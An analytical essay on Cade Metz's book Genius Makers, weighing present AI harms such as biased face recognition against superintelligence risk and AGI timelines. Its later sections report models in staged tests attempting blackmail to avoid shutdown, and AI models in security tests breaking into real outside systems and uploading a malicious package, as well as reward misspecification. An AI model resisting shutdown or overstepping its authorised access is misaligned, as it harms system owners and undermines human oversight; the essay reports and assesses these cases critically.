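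Only part of the programme dealt with superintelligence. The main sessions after the opening overview covered jobs, how and when people might create human-level AI, a possible intelligence explosion, and law. Musk spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion, alongside Bostrom, the computer scientist Bart Selman, and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype founder who helped fund the conference. Yudkowsky and Shane Legg sat on that session's panel.

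The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) lists more than seventy participants. Eleven of them worked for DeepMind or for Google, the company Musk most distrusted. They included all three of DeepMind's founders, Google's general counsel, and Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's who was at OpenAI a little over a year later. The list is incomplete, since the group photograph also shows Sam Harris and Yudkowsky. Neither the list nor the photograph includes Page, Altman, Hinton or LeCun, or two members of the organising committee, Peter Norvig of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

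The meeting produced an open letter and a list of research priorities. Musk also promised $10 million in grants for research on making AI safe, which *The Scouts* describes as the first programme of its kind. The sum was about 1.5 per cent of what Google had paid for DeepMind a year earlier.

Bostrom remembered being moved to see people who had thought each other crazy sit down over lunch and some wine and find each other reasonable. The podcast credits the conference with bringing safety research into the academic mainstream. These are fond memories from people who were there, and Bostrom's book and AlphaGo were also helping to make the subject mainstream, so nobody can say how much the conference contributed. The podcast's claim does have some support from 2018, when Allan Dafoe, who worked at Bostrom's institute, told Metz that people could now discuss the risks without seeming "lost in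 science fiction". By then, both DeepMind and OpenAI had safety groups.

Metz's 2018 article reduces all this to one clause about the $10 million. He instead describes the institute's next big conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, which LeCun did attend. On the second day a moderator asked nine panellists in turn whether superintelligence was possible. Eight said yes. When Musk said "No", the room laughed because everyone knew he thought otherwise. The scene is much more engaging than a list of research priorities, but it makes the meeting look like a gathering around Musk. Metz doesn't mention Tegmark in the article. He describes the institute as a think tank for discussing existential risks and leaves out the sessions on jobs and liability law that had made Puerto Rico easier for ordinary researchers to attend.

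Metz's choice of scene also affects how the researchers come across. He quotes Etzioni's claim that Musk's supporters were philosophers, social scientists and writers, "not the researchers who are working on AI". The San Juan attendance list makes that claim hard to accept as it stands. Selman and Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, helped to organise the conference, and Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines. Attending did not mean agreeing with Musk, however, and Hassabis told Metz that he found Musk's views extreme, as he did Zuckerberg's.

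Metz criticizes Musk's manner more than his message. He writes that scientists may mock Musk's "Chicken Little routine" but seem to be moving towards his point of view. Five years later, Metz and his colleagues called Musk's argument with Page prescient.

### Did fear restrain the builders?

The 2023 article describes a "brain-stretching paradox" in which the people who say they fear AI most are often the keenest to build it. OpenAI is the obvious example. The blurb on Penguin Random House's page for *Genius Makers* places OpenAI in an "arms race" and calls it a lab founded by the "Silicon Valley kingpin Elon Musk", although Musk got the idea from Altman.

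In an email of 25 May, Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with the technology belonging to the world.

Musk explained in court why it should matter who builds a superintelligent machine first. He compared the machine to a very smart child, which nobody can control once it has grown up but whose parents can teach it to be honest and good before then (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On this view the builder does the teaching, so someone who stays out of the race for safety's sake has no say in how the machine turns out. Musk said Google had all the money, computers and talent. According to his *Complaint* (2024), Altman persuaded him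 to support a non-profit that would recruit leading scientists, release its technology as open source and act as a counterweight to DeepMind.

Open source is a remedy for one company having too much power, because nobody can use the technology to rule everybody else if everybody has it. But it doesn't help with the control problem and may make it worse, because careless people get the technology too. The founders' emails suggest that they were very concerned about power. In messages that Tech Emails has collected from the trial, Altman describes the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", and another message mentions the fear that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". Fear of a rival was part of the founders' motivation, and it gave them a reason to hurry.

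On 19 February 2016, three weeks after DeepMind unveiled AlphaGo, Musk wrote in an email that OpenAI has published that the chance of DeepMind succeeding "increases every year". Six days later, Altman asked him for $20 million a year for three years. By July 2017, Sutskever was telling colleagues that spending on hardware would have to rise exponentially. Musk gave a total of at least $38 million, nearly four times what he had promised in San Juan for safety research, but a non-profit could not raise enough money. Four people told Metz and colleagues that Musk tried that winter to take control of OpenAI and join it to Tesla. He failed and left, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

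OpenAI's lawyers used this history against Musk. William Savitt implied in cross-examination that Musk's safety concerns sharpened whenever someone else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Musk had testified that the only way to stop AI "killing us all" was to keep it from anyone trying to make money, and then acknowledged that his own company xAI was for-profit. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman said that Musk had wanted both profit and control, and defended OpenAI's own move to a for-profit structure as the only way to pay for safe and powerful AI. Both men had an interest in winning the lawsuit, but the Times had reported Musk's bid for control in 2023, before he sued, so the account wasn't invented for the trial. The bid doesn't prove that his fear was fake, because someone who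 believes AI is dangerous under the wrong people will tend to want control of it.

Any group can use the founders' argument. In 2010, DeepMind's founders already believed that understanding the risks made them uniquely fit to protect the world. OpenAI's founders believed something similar about themselves, and feared DeepMind. Dario Amodei and a group of colleagues then left OpenAI because they thought it had become too commercial, and founded Anthropic in 2021 to build AI under tighter controls. Each group may have been sincere, and may even have been right about the one before it, but each added another laboratory to the race.

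Fear did restrain the builders in smaller ways. DeepMind's founders turned down a bigger payout from Facebook because Zuckerberg wouldn't accept their conditions on military use and ethical oversight. Musk called for regulation and voluntary moratoria, but his lawyers complained, in a filing that legalpdf reposted, that this "largely fell on deaf ears". Altman and Amodei both signed the Asilomar principles, under which teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Tegmark now finds it depressing how some of the principles have aged.

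In July 2026 Musk told The Economist that backing OpenAI had sped up the race he wanted to slow, and he gave Anthropic's split from it as an example, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). By then a jury had found that he had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge had dismissed the case. His admission deserves some weight because it counts against his own decision. Google also rushed out its own chatbot after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, which supports his claim.

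It's harder to say how much slower research itself would have been without OpenAI. AlphaGo had beaten the European champion before OpenAI opened, and Google already had the money and the people. Altman was probably right that someone would build the technology anyway. He and Musk seem to have been wrong to assume that a second well-funded competitor would make the first one more careful.

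## Future danger and present harm

The summary line beneath the headline of Metz's 2018 article on Musk and Zuckerberg contrasts the moguls' disagreement about the risks of "something that doesn't exist yet" with the unintended consequences of AI that the rest of Silicon Valley is already learning about. *Genius Makers* divides the subject in much the same way. The Los Angeles Times review *AI’s humble beginnings and potentially sinister future* (2021) says that Metz gives the believers in AGI "their due" but "clearly sides" with people who think it may never arrive, or not for a long time, and who would rather deal with the harm AI does now.

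In the article itself, Metz connects future danger and present harm more closely. He describes Musk asking the industry to think about unintended consequences before it releases what it is building. He ends with Hassabis, who thinks things will get serious only in the coming decades but treats Facebook's recent troubles as a warning. On that view, present harms are early evidence of the future danger rather than a competing concern.

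### Faces, fakes and the Pentagon

*Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* (Metz, 2021) covers bias in face recognition at length. Metz adapted the article from the book, and the Times ran it the day before the book came out. In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a young software engineer in Brooklyn, found that Google Photos had sorted more than 80 pictures of a Black friend into a folder labelled "gorillas". Google removed "gorilla" as a category, which stopped the insulting label but did not improve what the network had learned.

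Two years later Deborah Raji, aged 21, was working at Clarifai, a New York start-up that planned to sell image recognition to businesses and police departments. She scrolled through the faces the company used for training and saw that more than 80 per cent were white, and more than 70 per cent of those were male. Clarifai was also training a pornography filter on images from pornography sites and, as harmless examples, stock photographs. Because the people in the stock photographs were mostly white and those in the pornography were not, the filter was learning to use skin colour to tell the two sets apart, and so to identify Black people as pornographic.

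Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that a face-detection system failed to detect her face until she put on a white Halloween mask. She and Timnit Gebru, then at Stanford, tested commercial services that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The services were wrong about 1 per cent of the time for lighter-skinned men. For darker-skinned women, Microsoft's was wrong about 21 per cent of the time and IBM's 35 per cent. Buolamwini and Deborah Raji then found that an Amazon service misidentified darker-skinned women as men 31 per cent of the time and made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

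An Amazon executive replied that these tests were inconsistent with how the service was meant to work. He was partly right, because guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching a face to a police file, and the error rate for one doesn't establish the error rate for the other. But the police have little reason to trust a service on the harder task when it fails so unevenly on the easier one. In June 2020 Amazon said it would not let the police use its technology for at least a year.

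Gebru counted six other Black people among more than 5,500 attendees at a 2016 AI conference in Barcelona. Afterwards she wrote, "I'm not worried about machines taking over the world", and said she was worried about groupthink and arrogance among the people building them. Google hired her to work with Margaret Mitchell, who had complained that AI had a "sea of dudes" problem. In December 2020 Google pushed Gebru out after a dispute over a paper on bias in language models, and it fired Mitchell early the next year.

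The book's material on faked images centres on Ian Goodfellow, who brought a new technique to Google in 2014. According to the Goodreads notes of a reader named Max, one neural network produces an image, a second checks it for flaws, and the first produces another, over countless rounds, until nobody can tell the result from a real photograph. After the misinformation of the 2016 election, people began to see the technique as a means of deception, and Goodfellow moved into AI security. Max also writes that researchers fooled an AI system by sticking a few Post-it notes on a stop sign.

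The Pentagon contract was worth $9 million, slightly less than Musk had promised in San Juan for safety research. Metz's 2018 article calls this "chicken feed" for Google, but more than 4,000 employees signed a petition against the contract, and executives said they would not renew it. John Gilbey, who reviewed the book for Times Higher Education, doubted that people who refuse such work could change the course of events by themselves.

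### How much room each danger gets

An anonymous reviewer on the site Prometheus Root estimates that ethics and bias take up "roughly ten pages out of three hundred", and complains that most of the eight women the book names appear there. The chapter "Anti-Hype" runs fifteen pages, so Gebru, Mitchell and Raji probably get no more room than the billionaires' worries about superintelligence. Present harms get more space only if one also counts fakes, propaganda and military work, which together fill most of one part of the book.

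Will Byrnes, in his Goodreads review, says that bias "is not a major focus of the book" and that Metz addresses it more directly in interviews. John Thornhill, in the Financial Times' *Genius Makers, by Cade Metz*, thinks that Metz does not fully spell out the consequences of the "sea of dudes" problem. Gilbey is more satisfied, and writes that Metz "doesn't pull his punches" about racist products and election manipulation. In any case, the Los Angeles Times reviewer's sense that Metz sides with those concerned about present harms can't be based on how many pages he gives to those harms.

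Genius Makers seems to treat present harm as more real than future danger, probably because of its order and tone. The warnings about superintelligence appear before the part called "Turmoil", as a counterweight to hype, and AGI returns near the end under the title "Religion". In between, the book describes things that actually went wrong. In the adapted article, Metz describes the harms through people such as Raji at her desk, and he gives numbers. In his newspaper articles, the existential warnings come from rich men at dinners and birthday parties, and he explains their fears by naming films.

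Metz's upbringing may partly explain this. His father was an engineer at IBM, and Metz told Times Higher Education that he grew up on stories about the barcode, including one about protesters outside grocery shops who thought it was the "sign of the beast" that foretold the end of the world. He learned from this that new technology can raise fear as well as hope. When the magazine asked what should concern people about AI, he named autonomous weapons, bias against women and people of colour, and disinformation. He held to this view later in Wharton's *The People Behind the Machines*, where he says "These systems don't need to destroy the world", because making it harder to know what is real is bad enough.

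### Which should come first?

There is a good case for putting present harms first. Biased software has victims who can describe what happened to them, and researchers can measure the bias. Buolamwini published her error rates in early 2018. A year later Microsoft was backing a Washington State bill requiring government agencies to get a court order before using face recognition to look for specific people, and the bill passed. Nobody working on the control problem could point to anything similar, or tell whether a year of work had lowered the risk of extinction.

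Talking about a machine that might exist in thirty years can also benefit a company's leaders, because it draws attention away from the products they already sell to the police. Gebru later took this argument further in a 2024 paper with Émile Torres, which traced the race to build AGI to seven ideologies, beginning with transhumanism. Globaia, a site that summarises the paper, says these ideologies share "founders, funders and a family tree". Those ties may explain why rich people paid for research on future danger and not for Raji's, but they don't show whether a superintelligent machine would be dangerous.

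The treatment of Gebru and Mitchell supports a more practical argument. A company that forces out a researcher over a paper on biased language is unlikely to listen to one who says its newest model could kill people, so protecting critics now would also help with later dangers. Metz came close to saying this in a talk at the Computer History Museum two weeks after the book appeared. *Idealists, Big Tech, and AI* (Hackford, 2021) reports that he said companies often push out the people who challenge them. He also argued, as Bostrom would, that the industry's habit of releasing a product and patching it later won't work with AI, which needs testing first.

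The risk advocates reply that both problems deserve work, and their own conference in San Juan had sessions on jobs and law. They add that safety work needs to start early. At Palm Springs in 2018, Sam Harris warned that the world was in an arms race towards AI, so researchers might not have the time they needed to make superintelligence safe. Hassabis was calmer but reached a similar conclusion. *Robotic futures* (Fallows, 2021) quotes a passage from the book in which he agrees with the sceptics that superintelligence is many years away, but believes that it is possible and could be dangerous, and wants to use "the downtime, when things are calm" to prepare.

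Metz's own reporting on face recognition supports them on this point. Alciné posted his screenshot in June 2015, and in June 2020 Amazon paused its sales to the police for one year. It took five years to get one company to pause, even though anyone with a phone could see this kind of mistake and the researchers could measure it. Safeguards against something harder to see would presumably take longer, so it would be unwise to wait until it exists to start on them.

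Like the boat in OpenAI's racing game, the Clarifai filter learned what its training rewarded, which differed from what its makers wanted. So some work on present harms is also work on the control problem. The two overlap only partly, because Clarifai could choose better photographs and retrain the filter, whereas the machine Bostrom imagines would have reason to prevent retraining. Agreeing that both problems deserve work also doesn't settle how to divide a research budget or the three hundred pages of Metz's book between them.

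### How near was AGI?

The answer depends a good deal on when AGI will arrive. If it was a century away in 2021, a few years' delay in preparing for it would hardly have mattered, and Raji's problem was urgent. But the delay could have mattered a lot if AGI was only fifteen years away. Chace reports that in the book Hassabis thinks AGI might arrive by the end of this century, while Sam Altman expects it much sooner, maybe within a couple of decades. According to the publisher's description, Hinton and Hassabis also disagreed about the speed.

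One of Chace's quibbles was that Metz never says how far he thinks AI had come. People in the field were arguing fiercely about whether AI had made real progress or was mostly hype. Chace thought the quarrel came partly from different definitions of intelligence, but that the answer was "hugely significant". He wrote that if either Hassabis or Altman was right, people should be paying much more attention to the implications.

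The best-known doubter in the book is Gary Marcus, a psychologist and entrepreneur whom Metz calls a "lovable narcissist". In a conversation for the World Science Festival, Marcus says that language models approximate how people use words. More data improves the approximation, but he thinks it was always obvious that this would not be enough for AGI. In an exchange published on Marcus's site, a guest argued that computer scientists "vastly overestimate" their ability to create AGI and underrate what psychologists, and even poets, know about being human. The guest still thought that people would probably build an artificial mind someday.

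At the museum, Metz said that AI was not even close to human-like general intelligence, because recognising words or faces is very different from reasoning, and small children cope with uncertainty better than any machine. He did not dismiss the hope of getting there, and told a Deloitte podcast that every technical development begins with a belief that it is possible. But reviewers came away from the book with very different impressions. Kirkus wrote, perhaps jokingly, that it "makes a convincing case" that genuine AI is on the horizon. The Christian Science Monitor's *Machines that learn* described AI as "still in its infancy". Thornhill objected that Metz leaves the ambition to build AGI "largely unchallenged", which is nearly the opposite of what the Los Angeles Times reviewer had found. Fallows concluded that disaster is not under way but is possible.

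That much disagreement suggests that Chace was right. Several reviewers praised Metz's restraint, including the Washington Post's reviewer, excerpted on Book Marks, and Moritz Müller-Freitag, who had co-founded an AI company with one of Hinton's former students. But Metz avoids hyperbole partly by not judging, so he doesn't test the builders' promises or the advocates' fears.

Predicted dates have since moved much earlier, although "might arrive by 2100" never ruled out an earlier date. In January 2026 Hassabis said human-level AGI was "five to 10 years" away, Fortune (2026) reported, which means 2036 at the latest. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award with Hinton, told Fortune that nobody will reach human-level intelligence by training on text alone, and that machines need to learn from the physical world.

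AI has certainly improved faster than Metz expected, and "not even close" no longer describes it. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent then scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for a new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). In the same month, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that settled a problem in theoretical computer science open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

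It isn't AGI either. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none of them met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The philosopher Shannon Vallor said in 2025, in an MIT Technology Review article reposted as leaf.dance's *Are you feeling it?*, that AGI "doesn't exist", unlike computers or the internet. This is still true, but it is a much weaker reason to put off thinking about AGI than it was then.

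Marcus may also have been right that more data would not be enough. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. But it doesn't follow from Marcus's point that the missing ideas would take a long time to find. Some risk advocates also share his doubts about language models. Davis mentions Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, who expects these models to plateau before something more like the brain overtakes them. Byrnes thinks a plateau would delay the danger but not remove it.

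All of this is relevant to how soon the danger might come. A proof in computer science provides no evidence about what goals a superintelligent machine would have.

### Hinton and the evidence since 2023

Geoffrey Hinton's change of view is awkward for the book because Metz made him its hero. The journalist Robert Wright, who first interviewed Hinton in 1983, contrasts the "ebullient advocate" he met then with the sombre man who now warns of catastrophe, and thinks that not even Hinton had grasped in 1983 where his approach would lead (Wright, 2026). In *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023), Hinton says that getting more control is a sub-goal that "helps with almost all goals", which is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, and that nobody knows how to prevent machines from wanting it.

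Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) reports that Hinton put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within twenty years at 20 per cent. The figure Davis quoted to Metz, more than 50 per cent, had no time limit, so the two don't contradict each other. But they differ so much that they are best read as a sign that Hinton is very worried.

Hinton's warnings refute Etzioni's claim at Palm Springs that worry about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists, at least as a description of the field after 2023. They don't show that Hinton is right. He knows as much as anyone about how neural networks learn, but forecasting what much more capable ones will do is a different skill, and LeCun, who has a similar record, disagrees with him. Hinton replies that models have already tried to blackmail engineers to avoid a shutdown. Bostrom predicted this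 behaviour, but those cases came from staged tests, which show what a model can do in a situation designed to elicit it.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed incidents involving real targets. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

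Like the paperclip machine, these models did harm without malice while pursuing a task that people had given them. The incidents are good evidence that ordinary training can produce such behaviour, and that a company with a large safety staff can fail to notice what its models are connected to. They are much weaker evidence about extinction, because the models had no goal beyond the task, as far as Anthropic could tell, and did not resist anyone who tried to stop them. The incidents also count as present harm to whoever owned the systems, so they would have no obvious place in Metz's standfirst.

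Other present harms have reached the courts. Eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, following Florida in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026), they allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that its protections for young users lead the industry. In his 2021 museum talk, Metz worried about personalised technology that gives people what they want without challenging them as a friend or therapist would. If the allegations hold up, he deserves credit for raising that concern, and the case for working on present harms is stronger than the one he made in the book. They would also be a small example of a company failing to make a model behave as intended. But the existential argument concerns a machine that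 its makers can no longer correct or withdraw, as OpenAI still can with ChatGPT.

The military question has also returned. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026, although a California court had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Gilbey's doubt about how much refusal can achieve looks better founded now than after Google's employees won in 2018. The dispute is also a counterexample to the complaint that people who fear superintelligence neglect present problems. Anthropic's founders share that fear, and they went to court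 over what the Pentagon might do with models it could already use.
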